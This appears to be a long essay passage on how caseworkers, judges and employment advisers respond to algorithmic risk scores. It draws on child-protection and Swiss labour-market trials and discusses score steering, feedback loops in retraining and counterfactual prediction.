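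These caseworkers steered the algorithm, much as the modellers in the Graz story steered caseworkers. Saxena and Guha say that, as a result, the data no longer reflect the children's mental health needs. A risk model trained on those records would partly reflect what caseworkers had wanted the state to pay. Meetings and interviews are good evidence of why staff alter ratings, but not of how often they do it.

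Allegheny's screeners have less room to do this because their tool takes most of its data from official records, but they do choose which types of allegation to enter. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues about not wanting "to go super crazy on allegations" if that would push the score up unfairly.

### Guessing at the model's logic

Caseworkers can't usefully alter an input unless they have some idea of how it affects the score. Allegheny publishes technical reports on its tool, but it told the screeners little about the model because the designers feared that staff would manipulate the data to get the scores they wanted. Kawakami and colleagues found that most of the staff knew very little about how the tool worked, even after using it for years, and one screener compared relying on it to "religious faith".

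So the staff investigated the tool themselves. They bet on what a family's score would be and discussed surprising results with colleagues. Some ran the tool without a relative and then with the relative included to see how the score changed.

The screeners were right about much of how the model works, such as that earlier reports and younger children raise the score. But many believed that larger families always get higher scores, when the model adds to the score for more parents and alleged perpetrators but subtracts for more children. One screener thought the allegations made no difference, then saw a score rise after adding some.

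One supervisor ran the same case several times and saw the score fall from 14 to 7, although the inputs didn't seem to have changed. Rerunning a case can reveal a change in the model or its data, but experiences like this led staff to think the tool was oversensitive or unreliable, rather than to doubt the county's intentions.

The Douglas teams also guessed at scores, and some of their guesses were based on the mistaken belief that a parent's criminal record would raise the score. The model didn't use criminal records. One caseworker said that if a family in which a child had died didn't get a high score, there must be a problem with the tool. This caseworker had a firm expectation without years of past scores to learn from, so even an honest low score for such a family would have immediately damaged the tool's credibility with them.

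### Is any of this strategic mistrust?

Strategic mistrust requires a belief about why the modeller chose the score. The Douglas teams' doubts were mostly about what information the model could take into account. They complained that it relied too much on history, overweighted certain risk factors and missed the context. None of these complaints was about the county's motives. The tool was also too new for them to have noticed a shift in its scores.

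The Wisconsin caseworkers behaved strategically, but they weren't reacting to steering. Their plan depended on the algorithm responding predictably to whatever they entered.

The Allegheny interviews come closer. One screener wanted the tool to feel "collaborative versus telling me what to do". Others said that when they questioned a score, they got explanations of why it was right. These staff believed that the county wanted them to follow the scores, but Kawakami and colleagues quote nobody who accused the county of setting the scores to get particular decisions. The clearest suspicion of manipulation was the designers' suspicion of the screeners, which led the county to withhold information.

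Explanations other than strategic mistrust fit most of what the caseworkers did. The screener who knew that a father was in jail had private information. Workload could push staff to go against a score or to follow it. One supervisor closed a case with a score of 13 partly to spare the investigators, while others followed the high-risk default to avoid writing an explanation.

Fear of blame can also lead screeners either to override a score or to follow one they doubt. A screener who fears being blamed for missing an abused child may investigate despite a low score. But one who fears the monthly meeting may follow a high score that they consider wrong, even if they suspect steering. In Douglas, a team that had decided to close a case worried that a supervisor would overturn the decision "because of the score". Strategic mistrust could therefore go unnoticed in some caseworkers who comply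 with scores.

Finally, caseworkers and modellers may have different goals. Many of Allegheny's screeners wanted to know whether a child was safe now, whereas the tool predicts removal over two years. Some rejected basing decisions on long-term risk at all. This alternative is the hardest to rule out, because in the game-theoretic models a difference in goals also gives the modeller a reason to steer. But a caseworker could disagree with the agency for years and start to suspect the scores only after the scores changed.

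Each of these explanations makes a different prediction from strategic mistrust. Suppose the agency raised women's scores, and our adviser then stopped sending high-scoring women on courses.

| Other explanation | Test | If it is the reason | If strategic mistrust is the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Give her written files on clients she has never met | She follows the scores again | She still discounts them |
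| Workload | Compare busy weeks with quiet ones | She discounts the scores more in one than in the other | She discounts them equally in both |
| Blame avoidance | Guarantee that nobody will hold her responsible for following a score | She follows the scores again | She still discounts them |
| Different goals | Ask her to estimate each client's risk before she decides | Her estimate is close to the score, but she decides differently | Her estimate is lower than the score |

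These tests assume that only one reason explains a caseworker's decisions. If she is both suspicious and overworked, for example, her decisions may still vary from week to week. None of the tests distinguishes strategic mistrust from an ordinary belief that the scores are too high. To do that, researchers would have to change what she believes about the agency's intentions while keeping the scores the same.

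Researchers could test whether a suspected motive changes how advisers use scores by running a training exercise with invented clients. Every adviser would see the same files, in which the women's scores are ten points higher than last year's. The researchers would tell one group that a software fault had added the ten points, and another that the agency had added them to fill its courses. Both groups should then subtract ten points from the women's scores. If only the second group also discounted the men's scores, which nobody had changed, the difference would come from the supposed motive. To detect a fall from 60% to 50% in how often advisers follow the men's scores, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, each group would have to make about 390 decisions about men. More would be needed if a few people made them all, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

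Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with caseworkers, or a field study in which an agency deliberately shifted its scores and the caseworkers found out. The closest real case is the accidental software fault in Allegheny.

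## Do a system's goals fail when caseworkers stop responding as planned?

An agency publishes risk scores to achieve a goal, such as less long-term unemployment or fewer injured children. Field studies have shown caseworkers responding to scores in ways nobody planned, though none has shown them discounting scores because they suspect steering. Two randomised trials also followed what happened to clients.

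### The guess inside every forecast

Suppose an employment service wants to know in advance whether its scores will narrow the gap between women's and men's long-term unemployment. Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, show how to forecast this from existing records. For each gender, the service adds up the following product over every combination of features *x* and decision *d*:

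P(outcome | *x*, *d*) × P(*x*) × P_new(*d* | *x*).

The records supply the first two terms, which are how often clients with given features became long-term unemployed after a given decision, and how common those features are among women or men. The third term is how often caseworkers will make each decision once they have the scores. No record contains that, so the modeller has to assume it.

The forecast also depends on courses working as well as they did before and the same kinds of people registering. The records must include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The forecast may also fail if caseworkers start making unprecedented decisions, such as sending women on a course that only men have taken.

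Zezulka and Genin illustrate the method with an invented employment service. Half its clients are women, and 60% of the women and 20% of the men have care duties. One client in five has more education than the rest. A client's risk of long-term unemployment starts at 50%. Care duties add 30 percentage points, while extra education and a course each subtract 20. Before it has scores, the service gives courses to a random 40% of clients. Under this policy, 56% of women and 44% of men become long-term unemployed, a gap of 12 points.

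The service then gives its courses to the 40% of clients with the highest risk scores. These are the clients with care duties, so 60% of women and 20% of men now get a course. Long-term unemployment falls to 52% among women and rises to 48% among men, which cuts the gap to four points. The overall rate stays at 50%, because a course helps every client equally in this model.

These figures assume that the scores alone decide who gets a course. Zezulka and Genin leave scores that merely inform caseworkers to future work, but a simple version is easy to add. If caseworkers follow the score in a share *c* of cases and assign the rest at random as before, the gap is

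12 − 8*c* points.

If they follow it in half the cases, the gap is eight points, so the service gets half the improvement it planned.

The outcome also depends on which scores advisers ignore. Suppose they follow the scores for men but keep giving courses to a random 40% of women. They still follow the scores in half of all cases, and the gap is again eight points. But women are no better off than before the scores were introduced, and men are worse off. A quarter of the course places stay empty, and overall long-term unemployment rises to 52%.

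In the Graz story, the caseworkers act against the label. If every adviser in the invented service reserved courses for clients without care duties, about 27% of women and 53% of men would get a course, and the gap would widen to 17 points. If half the advisers did this and half followed the scores, the gap would be almost 11 points, and the service would lose most of the planned improvement.

### Extra meetings for the wrong clients

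*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) describes how an employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg tested what its caseworkers would do. The study covers 3,183 clients who registered between October 2013 and February 2014 and the 86 caseworkers who handled them.

After the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the client's motivation and job search and estimated how many days the client would need to find work. An algorithm combined the answers with official records to produce its own estimate. Caseworkers saw this estimate on a coloured "barometer" for a random half of their clients. The service hoped they would give early support to clients who were predicted to take a long time to find work.

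Caseworkers gave more attention to clients who were predicted to be unemployed for a short time. When the algorithm predicted 90 days or less, seeing the prediction made a caseworker about six percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting within 30 days. Longer predictions had little effect. Under official guidelines, caseworkers were supposed to do the reverse, meeting clients with good prospects every two months and those at high risk of long-term unemployment every month. Apart from meetings, the study measured three kinds of effort, and none noticeably changed: the use of training programmes, the use of sanctions and the number of job applications caseworkers required.

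The extra meetings may have helped. Among clients with short predictions, those whose caseworkers saw the prediction were nearly seven percentage points more likely to find a job within three months. They didn't earn less afterwards or return to unemployment more often. After a year, the estimated gain was about five points, but it was no longer clearly larger than the gain for other clients. Clients with predictions above 180 days, whom the service most wanted to help, found work at about the same rate whether or not their caseworkers saw the prediction.

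When caseworkers couldn't see the prediction, they didn't hold more meetings with the clients they themselves expected to find work quickly. This is some evidence against one possible explanation, "cream-skimming", in which staff concentrate on easy cases to improve their results.

Arni and Körtner suggest that the caseworkers wanted to avoid blame. The Swiss system rates employment offices partly on how fast clients leave benefits, and supervisors discuss the results with their staff. If a client stays unemployed for a long time, a caseworker can usually say the case was difficult, but that is harder to argue when the algorithm predicted a job within 60 days.

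In their model, a supervisor expects the client to find work within *κp* days, where *p* is the prediction and *κ* measures how much leeway the supervisor allows. The caseworker expects the client to need *b* days without extra help, and an effort of *e* shortens this to *b*(1 − *e*). To avoid blame, the caseworker needs an effort of at least

*e* = 1 − *κp*/*b*.

Suppose the supervisor allows no leeway, so *κ* is 1, and our adviser expects a client to need 100 days to find work. If the algorithm predicts 80 days, she has to shorten the client's unemployment by a fifth. If it predicts 150, she already expects to meet the target. But if she expects the client to need 300 days and the algorithm predicts 80, she would have to cut the time by almost three quarters, and she may decide it isn't worth trying. The model therefore implies that caseworkers will work hardest when they expect a quick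 result and the algorithm also predicts one.

Meetings did increase most for those clients, by about 13 points. But they fell by 7 points when both the caseworker and the algorithm expected 91 to 180 days. The model doesn't predict that fall, unless caseworkers took time from these clients to spend on others. Arni and Körtner built the model to explain results they already had, and they assume supervisors looked at the predictions when judging staff.

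The clients who got the extra meetings had good prospects only according to the algorithm, which predicted poorly. Its predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. When the algorithm predicted 100 more days of unemployment for one client than for another, the actual difference averaged about four days. So even if caseworkers had done what the service wanted, they would have given the extra support to people who were hardly at greater risk than others.

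Early on, most of Fribourg's caseworkers refused to fill in the project's questionnaire until supervisors made it more or less compulsory. But they objected to the extra paperwork, not to the motives behind the predictions. If Arni and Körtner are right about blame, caseworkers were worried about how a supervisor would use a prediction, and they could worry about that even if they thought the prediction was reported completely honestly.

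### Better decisions without following the scores

*Better Together?*, discussed earlier for its findings on race, reports a better result from a child-protection trial in a large Colorado county. The trial covered 4,681 children reported to the county between November 2020 and March 2022. The researchers randomly divided the children's households into two groups. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate and could see risk scores for only one group.

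The tool resembled Allegheny's, but it relied mostly on the family's history with child protection and didn't use the new allegation. Nobody had to consult it, but teams wrote down the scores in at least 73% of the cases where scores were available.

Grimon and Mills, who ran the trial, measured harm with hospital records that the tool's developers hadn't used. Children in the group with scores went on to have fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. An index of six such kinds of visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower, and chance alone would produce a difference that large slightly less than 5% of the time. Injury admissions were 21% lower, but chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time.

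When teams had the scores, they investigated different children, though not more children overall or more of those with high scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams didn't have the scores. Children whose cases the teams closed also seem to have suffered less harm afterwards, which suggests the teams had become better at recognising safer families.

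A high score wasn't necessarily a good reason to investigate, because it often reflected a long history with the agency. Within the past year, the county had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, and another visit might have done little for them. According to the teams' notes, having the scores made teams more likely to discuss siblings and custody, and to refer to past and current events. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history and left teams more time to consider the new allegation in light of it. But they can't rule out that seeing any number, high or low, was enough to draw attention to that history.

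The tool may also have reduced disparities. In the group without scores, Black, Hispanic and low-income children and girls suffered more harm than other children. With scores, the estimated gaps were 50% to 80% smaller, but none of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the study reported a highly significant joint result, which the authors later traced to a problem with a software command.

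The evidence on investigations of Black children is more striking, but the whole trial included only 170 Black children. Among children with below-median scores, teams that could not see the scores were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. The rates were similar when teams could see the scores.

Fribourg's plan failed although nobody is known to have suspected the modellers. In Colorado, the tool seems to have protected children even though teams didn't investigate the ones with the highest scores. An agency therefore can't judge whether its system is working by counting how often staff follow the scores. An attempt to steer Colorado's teams could also have failed without any mistrust, since raising a child's score would probably not have made an investigation more likely.

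### How a trial can mislead

In both trials, the same people handled cases with and without scores. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that such a trial may measure a response that changes once every case has a score. They model judges who decide whether to detain defendants before trial. When a judge disagrees with the tool's recommendation, she follows it with probability *J*. Under their "low trust" rule, *J* falls as she sees more mistakes:

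*J* = *b* − *a* × (mistaken predictions seen ÷ all cases seen).

Suppose a judge would follow an error-free tool 60% of the time, so *b* is 0.6. Suppose also that *a* is 0.3 and a third of the predictions are wrong. If she sees predictions in half her cases, she sees a wrong one in a sixth of her cases, and *J* is 55%. Once every case has a prediction, she sees a wrong one in a third of her cases, and *J* drops to 50%. If the tool recommends detention 20 percentage points more often than she would order it, it raises detention by 11 points in the trial but by only 10 after the full launch.

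This difference depends on how the judge counts mistakes. If she divided them by the number of predictions she had seen, rather than by all her cases, *J* would be 50% in both situations and the trial would give the right answer. Under another of Raji and Liu's rules, judges follow a tool more readily when they see it more often, so the trial would underestimate the tool's effect. They call for further study of trials that vary the share of cases with predictions from judge to judge, for example by giving some judges a prediction in every case and others in none.

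They also ran a simulation with data from Dane County, Wisconsin, where one judge had seen a risk score in every even-numbered case. They divided the cases among simulated judges and corrected some of the tool's mistakes to imitate a more accurate tool. The original recommendations had matched the recorded outcomes about 54% of the time. When the simulated judges followed the low-trust rule, less accurate tools had less effect on their decisions. But the rule guarantees that result, so the simulation isn't evidence that real judges behave this way. The real judge may have followed the other rule, because the judge agreed with the recommendation somewhat more often on days when more of the cases had a score.

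The low-trust rule fits our adviser badly. It requires her to learn how each case turned out before she takes the next one, but she has to wait a year or more to find out. Raji and Liu's result for this rule also assumes that decisions don't affect outcomes, whereas courses are supposed to change them. The judge in the model also reacts to errors, not to anyone's motives.

Strategic mistrust could make a trial even more misleading, because caseworkers may take months to notice steering. Our adviser needed more than five months to detect a ten-point rise in the share of high scores. Suppose advisers in the invented employment service follow steered scores for five months, then become suspicious and return to assigning courses at random. Among clients who register in the first five months, the gender gap is four points, and the agency declares success. Over two years of registrations, the average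 gap is more than 10 points, close to the original 12.

A pilot with unaltered scores would miss the problem, because it would measure how advisers respond to scores they have no reason to suspect. The agency would then use that response to plan how to steer them.

Another weakness of trials like Fribourg's is that caseworkers could have found time for the extra meetings by seeing less of the clients whose predictions were hidden. If a client with a visible prediction gains a meeting that a client with a hidden one loses, the difference between the two groups is two meetings, although the total hasn't changed. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills looked for and found no sign that children with scores had benefited at the expense of the others, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule this out.

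### What the next model learns

Whatever caseworkers do with this year's scores affects the data for next year's model. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish two kinds of feedback loop that can result. In an outcome feedback loop, decisions change the outcomes that the modeller trains on, as in the earlier course example. In a model feedback loop, earlier predictions influence which cases get into the data. For example, a child-protection agency may learn little about the families it doesn't investigate.

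The invented employment service shows how an outcome feedback loop can damage a model even if every caseworker follows the scores. The table adds a second round to Zezulka and Genin's example. For each group, it lists the risk of long-term unemployment without a course, the rate in the original records, and the rate after a year in which everyone with care duties got a course.

| Clients | Risk without a course | Original records | After following the scores |
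|---|---|---|---|
| Care duties, less education | 80% | 72% | 60% |
| Care duties, more education | 60% | 52% | 40% |
| No care duties, less education | 50% | 42% | 50% |
| No care duties, more education | 30% | 22% | 30% |

If a modeller retrains on the new outcomes, the model will rank less educated clients without care duties as higher risk than more educated clients with care duties. The second group still has the higher risk without help, but it looks safer because all its members got a course. In the next round, even though nobody has disobeyed, these clients lose their places and the gender gap widens from four points to almost seven.

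If caseworkers had followed the scores in only half the cases, both groups would have had a rate of 46%. With less compliance, the retrained model would have kept the groups in the right order. Full compliance also means that every recent client with care duties got a course, so the modeller can't use the new data to estimate how such clients do without one. Caseworkers who depart from the scores can therefore preserve information the modeller needs, but this works only if she accounts for who got a course and the departures don't depend on things the records leave out. If an adviser overrides the score for clients she privately considers hopeless, her courses will look better than they are.

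The same problem affects medicine. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) assumes that doctors read a risk score as a patient's risk under ordinary care, without the score. But a model refitted after launch estimates the risk for patients whose doctors may have acted on the old score. One remedy is to keep a "hold-out" group of patients for whom doctors see no score, although those patients miss any benefit it brings.

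Risk scores can also be too high because the data behind them predate recent reforms. Liu and colleagues describe Koepke and Robinson's term for such scores, "zombie predictions." If a court starts a service that reduces rearrests, for example, a model trained on earlier defendants will overstate the risk for new ones.

If caseworkers change how they respond, the modeller may also misjudge how much influence her scores have. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a modeller who keeps retraining while her predictions affect the outcomes. In the simplest version, when she publishes a score *p*, the outcome rate is

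*s* + *βp*,

where *s* doesn't depend on the score and *β* is the strength of the score's influence. The earlier course example has this form, with *s* = 50% and *β* = −0.1.

If *s* and *β* stay the same, the modeller can work them out from three successive scores. In the course example, the score for women returning from childcare went from 50% to 45%, then to 45.5%. The first change was −5 points and the second +0.5. Dividing the second by the first gives −0.1, the correct value of *β*.

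Suppose the drop to 45% makes the advisers suspicious. They ignore the score and send only 20% of these women on courses, so 48% become long-term unemployed, and the modeller publishes 48% as the next score. The score had changed by −5 points and the outcome then changed by +3, which gives a *β* of −0.6. She concludes that her scores have six times as much influence as they originally had, when they now have none. She also estimates, by the same method, that 75% of these women would become long-term unemployed if none of them took a course, while the true figure is 50%. Yet her score of 48% will be perfectly calibrated for as long as the advisers keep ignoring it.

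Hardt shows that the method fails when the response varies over time, unless the modeller knows something about how it varies. His results also show that retraining can stabilise if the response eventually does. But the score may settle at a level that reflects the advisers' suspicion rather than anything the agency wanted.

### When ignoring a score protects the client

A caseworker can protect a client by departing from a score if she has information that the model doesn't use. In the Colorado county, a child with no history of reports could have a low score even when the caller clearly alleged sexual abuse, which state law required the agency to investigate. A child with a long history of reports could have a high score even when the new allegation didn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

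Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured it, this rule did no better at preventing harm than teams who could see the scores and make their own decisions. It would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children, without a correspondingly greater reduction in harm to them.

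The modeller's goal can harm some clients even when their scores are accurate. In the invented employment service, Zezulka and Genin also tried a policy based on the Austrian proposal, which concentrates courses on clients with middling scores. The table shows the gender gap under both policies, assuming that caseworkers who don't follow the scores assign courses at random.

| Share of cases that follow the scores | Gap if highest risk comes first | Gap if middling risk comes first |
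|---|---|---|
| None | 12 points | 12 points |
| Half | 8 points | 14.7 points |
| All | 4 points | 17.3 points |

An adviser who ignores the scores harms women under the first policy but protects them under the second, so one can't tell whether an override is good for clients without first deciding what the system should achieve.

A prediction of who will stay unemployed doesn't show who would benefit from a course. Supporters of the Austrian proposal argue that courses do little for people with very good or very bad prospects, and that a service should spend its money where it helps most. Zezulka and Genin say that nobody has made a substantive case for treating predicted unemployment as a guide to who would benefit. In their invented service, the Austrian-style policy reduces overall long-term unemployment from 50% to 49.5%. This is because it gives courses to about 43% of clients instead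 of 40%, not because it chooses clients better, since a course helps everyone there equally. In the Swiss simulation, holding back courses from the people at highest risk didn't lower overall unemployment.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises a study by Stevenson and Doleac of how judges in Virginia used risk scores. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The public safety gains that the tool's designers had expected didn't appear. Someone who wanted the tool only to prevent crime will call this a failure, but people who think that young defendants deserve lighter sentences may think the judges were right to depart from the scores.

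A caseworker who objects to the agency's goal can still harm her client by overriding a score. In the invented service, if she wrongly suspects that a score is steering her and refuses a course to a less educated client with care duties, his risk of long-term unemployment is 80% instead of 60%. And if some advisers follow a policy while others quietly resist it, a client's chance of a course depends on who handles the case. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* also cites fieldwork by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court. They found that algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation, where staff were less accountable for how they used it.

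## What kind of prediction can modellers and caseworkers both rely on?

Modellers and caseworkers who disagree about who should get a course could still use the same prediction, as long as the modellers haven't built their own view into it. Zezulka and Genin argue that a score chosen for its consequences fails this condition, and that modellers should instead estimate what would happen to each client with and without a course. Economists have also studied a case in which the modeller chooses scores for their effect but must publish her rule and keep to it.

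### The case against steering

Zezulka and Genin's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who share out scarce help often haven't agreed on what it should achieve. Even when policymakers have agreed, they leave hard cases to caseworkers.
2. To steer decisions towards good results, a modeller needs a view about which results are good.
3. Her scores then mix facts about the client with her own aims, and a reader can't separate the two.
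4. Someone with different aims therefore can't use the scores to work out what to do, or to argue with a colleague.
5. Officials need predictions that people with different aims can all accept as a basis for discussion, so modellers shouldn't steer.

The last step rests on a democratic ideal that Zezulka and Genin take from the philosophers John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas. Someone could accept the first four steps and still think that a good enough result justifies steering.

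None of these steps requires anyone to discover the steering. An adviser who trusts a steered score completely still can't use it to pursue her own aims. The Graz story adds a separate prediction about behaviour. Zezulka and Genin write in one place that suspicion "may ultimately undermine" the modellers' goals and in another, more confidently, that one can expect it to. They support this with Habermas's theory of communication, in which a listener who discovers that a speaker was trying to produce an effect starts acting strategically too.

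The Graz caseworkers also have some reason to react as they do. They want to give places to clients at moderate risk. If they think the scores understate risk, a client labelled low risk may be at moderate risk, so they switch to the low-risk group. But the modellers lowered only women's scores. Men labelled low risk are in fact at low risk, and they get places because the caseworkers correct everyone's scores. Caseworkers who knew exactly what the modellers had done could have corrected only the women's scores.

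Zezulka and Genin doubt that modellers could use risk scores to steer decisions if they were open about doing so. Policymakers who knew of the intention would be too mistrustful to use the scores, and hiding it from them would be dishonest.

One objection is that a modeller isn't imposing her own values if the law already sets the goal, for example by requiring an employment service to narrow the gender gap. But that goal doesn't determine which of two women should get the last place on a course, so a caseworker choosing between them still needs to know what the course would do for each.

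### Two tests for a prediction

Zezulka and Genin propose two tests. A prediction is "decision-supportive" for someone if she can use it to judge her options accurately by her own goals and values. It is "discourse-supportive" if everyone in a discussion can use it to judge all the options by their own goals and by each other's.

They illustrate the difference with two caseworkers. Harry, who wants to spend money where it does the most good, has a list of the 100 clients who would gain most from training. Doris, who wants to help the neediest, has a list of the 100 who would do worst without it. Wallace is on her list but not on his. Each list helps its owner, but neither can settle their argument, because the lists don't show whether training would do nothing for Wallace or he only narrowly missed Harry's list.

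An ordinary forecast doesn't help them either, because it assumes that caseworkers will carry on as usual. Let *Y*₁ be a client's outcome with a course and *Y*₀ the outcome without one, and let *D* be 1 if the client gets a course and 0 if not. The forecast estimates

*Y* = *D* × *Y*₁ + (1 − *D*) × *Y*₀,

so it combines the effect of the course with a guess about who will get one.

Such a guess can be dangerous in medicine. In an example that Zezulka and Genin base on a 1997 study from Pittsburgh, a model predicts that pneumonia patients with asthma have a low risk of dying. Their risk is low because hospitals have been sending them straight to intensive care. A doctor who sees the low score and sends such a patient home withholds the care that kept the risk low.

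Zezulka and Genin propose counterfactual prediction, which estimates the outcome under each available decision. For example, a doctor would see a high risk if an asthmatic patient is sent home and a low risk if the same patient is admitted to hospital.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen make a related demand, which they call "explainability-in-context", of criminal-justice tools. They say developers should find out how a tool affects the people it scores, and ideally predict only behaviour that doesn't depend on the prediction. In one of their examples, judges jail men more readily because they wrongly believe that men are more likely to reoffend. If prison leads people to commit crimes, the records will eventually show more reoffending among men, and a model fitted to those records will treat being male as a risk factor.

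### Two clients and one place

Suppose our adviser has one course place and two clients.

| Chance of long-term unemployment | Client A | Client B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the course | 80% | 50% |
| With the course | 60% | 48% |
| Reduction | 20 points | 2 points |

Doris chooses A because A is worse off without help, and Harry chooses A because the course does more for A than for B. With ordinary risk scores, Harry might have chosen B, assuming that high-risk clients are beyond help. He and Doris would have thought they disagreed about values, when they actually disagreed about whether the course could help A.

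Some disagreements are real. If there is also a client C, whose risk falls from 90% to 87% with the course, Doris now prefers C and Harry still prefers A. The figures don't settle who is right, but both caseworkers can see that choosing C means a reduction of three points instead of 20. Doris may decide that this difference is too large to justify choosing C. A manager whose bosses count how many trainees find work might prefer B, since 52% of clients like B avoid long-term unemployment after the course, compared with 40% of clients like A. Her colleagues can point out that 50% of clients like B would have avoided it without the course.

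Suppose the modellers want A to get the place. They know that the caseworkers favour moderate risk, so they publish a single score of 50% for A. A and B now look identical, although the course would help A ten times as much. Doris has no reason to argue for A. If the adviser learns that A can't easily travel to the course, she has no figure to correct. With both estimates, she could keep the 80% and raise the 60%. She also can't use the scores to explain to a colleague why A got the place and B didn't.

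An unadjusted forecast would not show the course's effect either. If 10% of clients like A and 60% of clients like B used to get the course, their forecasts would be 78% and 48.8%. Both would be accurate, but the adviser could not work out from either one what difference the course makes.

The modellers in Graz could have tried this openly. If the caseworkers held back courses because they thought high-risk women wouldn't benefit, and the data suggested otherwise, the modellers could have shown them the estimates. The estimates wouldn't have persuaded a caseworker with other priorities, and this approach depends on the courses helping high-risk women. Zezulka and Genin cite Sharma and Wilder, who analysed randomised trials and found that a programme's benefit often doesn't rise steadily with a person's risk.

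### What the estimates assume

Nobody can observe the same client both with and without a course, so a modeller has to infer one of the outcomes from other clients. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, did this with more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child-protection hotline. They estimated the chance that someone would report a family again within six months if the county didn't investigate. To learn this from families the county hadn't investigated, they made three assumptions:

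- Investigating one family doesn't affect another family's outcome.
- The records contain everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and what would have happened without an investigation.
- Every kind of family had some chance of not being investigated.

The first assumption seems safe for a hotline but is less safe for job training, because a trained client may take a vacancy that another client would have filled.

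The second assumption is the hardest to accept, and no one can test it with the records alone. Coston and colleagues think it may be reasonable for the hotline, because their data included the screeners' own ratings of risk and danger. But caseworkers often know things the records leave out.

Suppose that half the clients like A are keen and half are discouraged, and the records don't distinguish them. A course cuts the risk from 70% to 50% for keen clients and from 90% to 70% for discouraged ones, so the average risk falls from 80% to 60%. Advisers can tell them apart and send 80% of the keen clients and 20% of the discouraged ones on courses. In the records, 54% of the trained clients and 86% of the others become long-term unemployed. The modeller concludes that the course cuts the risk by 32 percentage points, when it cuts it by 20.

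An ordinary score avoids these assumptions only until someone acts on it. An adviser who gives a client a course because the client's risk is high is assuming that the course will reduce that risk. A counterfactual estimate at least expresses that belief as a number that others can dispute. An agency can also replace the second assumption by allocating places by lottery when a course has more suitable applicants than places. The lottery makes the trained and untrained groups comparable, including in ways that nobody recorded. Zezulka and Genin point to work by Kim and Perdomo, who showed how to use data from randomised trials to build predictions that serve many goals at once.

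Zezulka and Genin also assume that publishing the two estimates doesn't change the true risks. They mention possible exceptions, such as doctors who treat a patient less carefully after reading that he will do well. They think the assumption is usually realistic because the people who make the decision don't teach the course or provide the care. It is harder to defend for employment advisers, who also counsel their clients. In the Fribourg trial, showing caseworkers a prediction of a quick return to work seems to have helped clients find jobs sooner. A client's risk without a course may therefore depend on the prediction his adviser has read.

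### Why honest estimates can look wrong

Comparing scores with outcomes is an unreliable way to check an ordinary score, and it is even less reliable for a counterfactual estimate. Suppose clients like A have a published risk of 80% without a course, half of them take the course, and 70% of the whole group become long-term unemployed. An adviser who compares the 80% with the 70% could easily conclude that the agency is inflating its scores.

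Coston and colleagues had the same problem. They first simulated 100,000 cases for which they knew the outcome both with and without an intervention. The usual check favoured an ordinary model, even though the counterfactual model better predicted the outcome without one. In the Allegheny data, the usual check made the counterfactual model appear to overestimate risk, because the recorded outcomes included those of families the county had helped.

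They therefore used a "doubly robust" check, which combines two models. One predicts a family's risk without an investigation, *s*. The other predicts its chance of being investigated, *π*. With *T* = 1 for an investigated family and 0 otherwise, each family contributes

*s* + [(1 − *T*) / (1 − *π*)] × (*Y* − *s*).

An investigated family contributes only its predicted risk to the average. A family that isn't investigated also contributes its prediction error, which the formula scales up to represent the investigated families too. Suppose the first model puts the risk at 40%, the true figure is 50%, and the county investigates half of such families. The errors average ten points among the half it doesn't investigate. The formula doubles them, so the average over all families is 40% + ½ × 2 × 10 points = 50%. The method can give the right answer if either of the two models is right, but it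 still depends on the records leaving out nothing important.

By this check, the counterfactual model was better. Coston and colleagues also looked at children whom the county had later placed outside their homes. If each model had flagged half of all cases for investigation, the ordinary model would have caught just over half of these children, and the counterfactual model 73%.

However, they couldn't predict removal from the home, which the county's tool predicts, because removals are recorded only for families under investigation. They predicted new reports instead, the outcome that Allegheny had dropped from its own tool in 2018. A modeller who needs an outcome that can be observed whichever decision is made may have to settle for one that matters less.

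Small effects are also very hard to verify. With a lottery and the same standard of proof as in the earlier calculations, an agency would need about 64 clients like A in each group to detect a fall from 80% to 60%. It would need about 7,700 in each group to detect B's fall from 50% to 48%, so an office could check the claim about A, but only a large service could check the one about B.

### An experiment in Switzerland

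*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports on a trial of counterfactual predictions in 21 Swiss employment offices in 2005. The researchers randomly chose about half the regular caseworkers to receive the predictions. For each client, a website showed these caseworkers how many months of stable employment to expect over the next year under each type of programme. One client's estimates were 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with job-search training. The site showed the best options in green and the worst in red, and caseworkers remained free to choose.

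Caseworkers mostly ignored the predictions, looking at them for only 37% of their clients, and 15% of caseworkers never looked at all. Outside Geneva, where hardly anyone used the system, caseworkers chose the top-rated option for 12% of clients, the same rate as caseworkers without access to the predictions.

Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers either trusted their own judgement more or feared that a national system would later restrict their freedom. A similar Canadian system was never trialled, partly because of data security concerns and partly because frontline staff saw it as a threat to their jobs. Good predictions therefore don't remove every reason for mistrust, since caseworkers can believe them and still worry about how the agency will use them.

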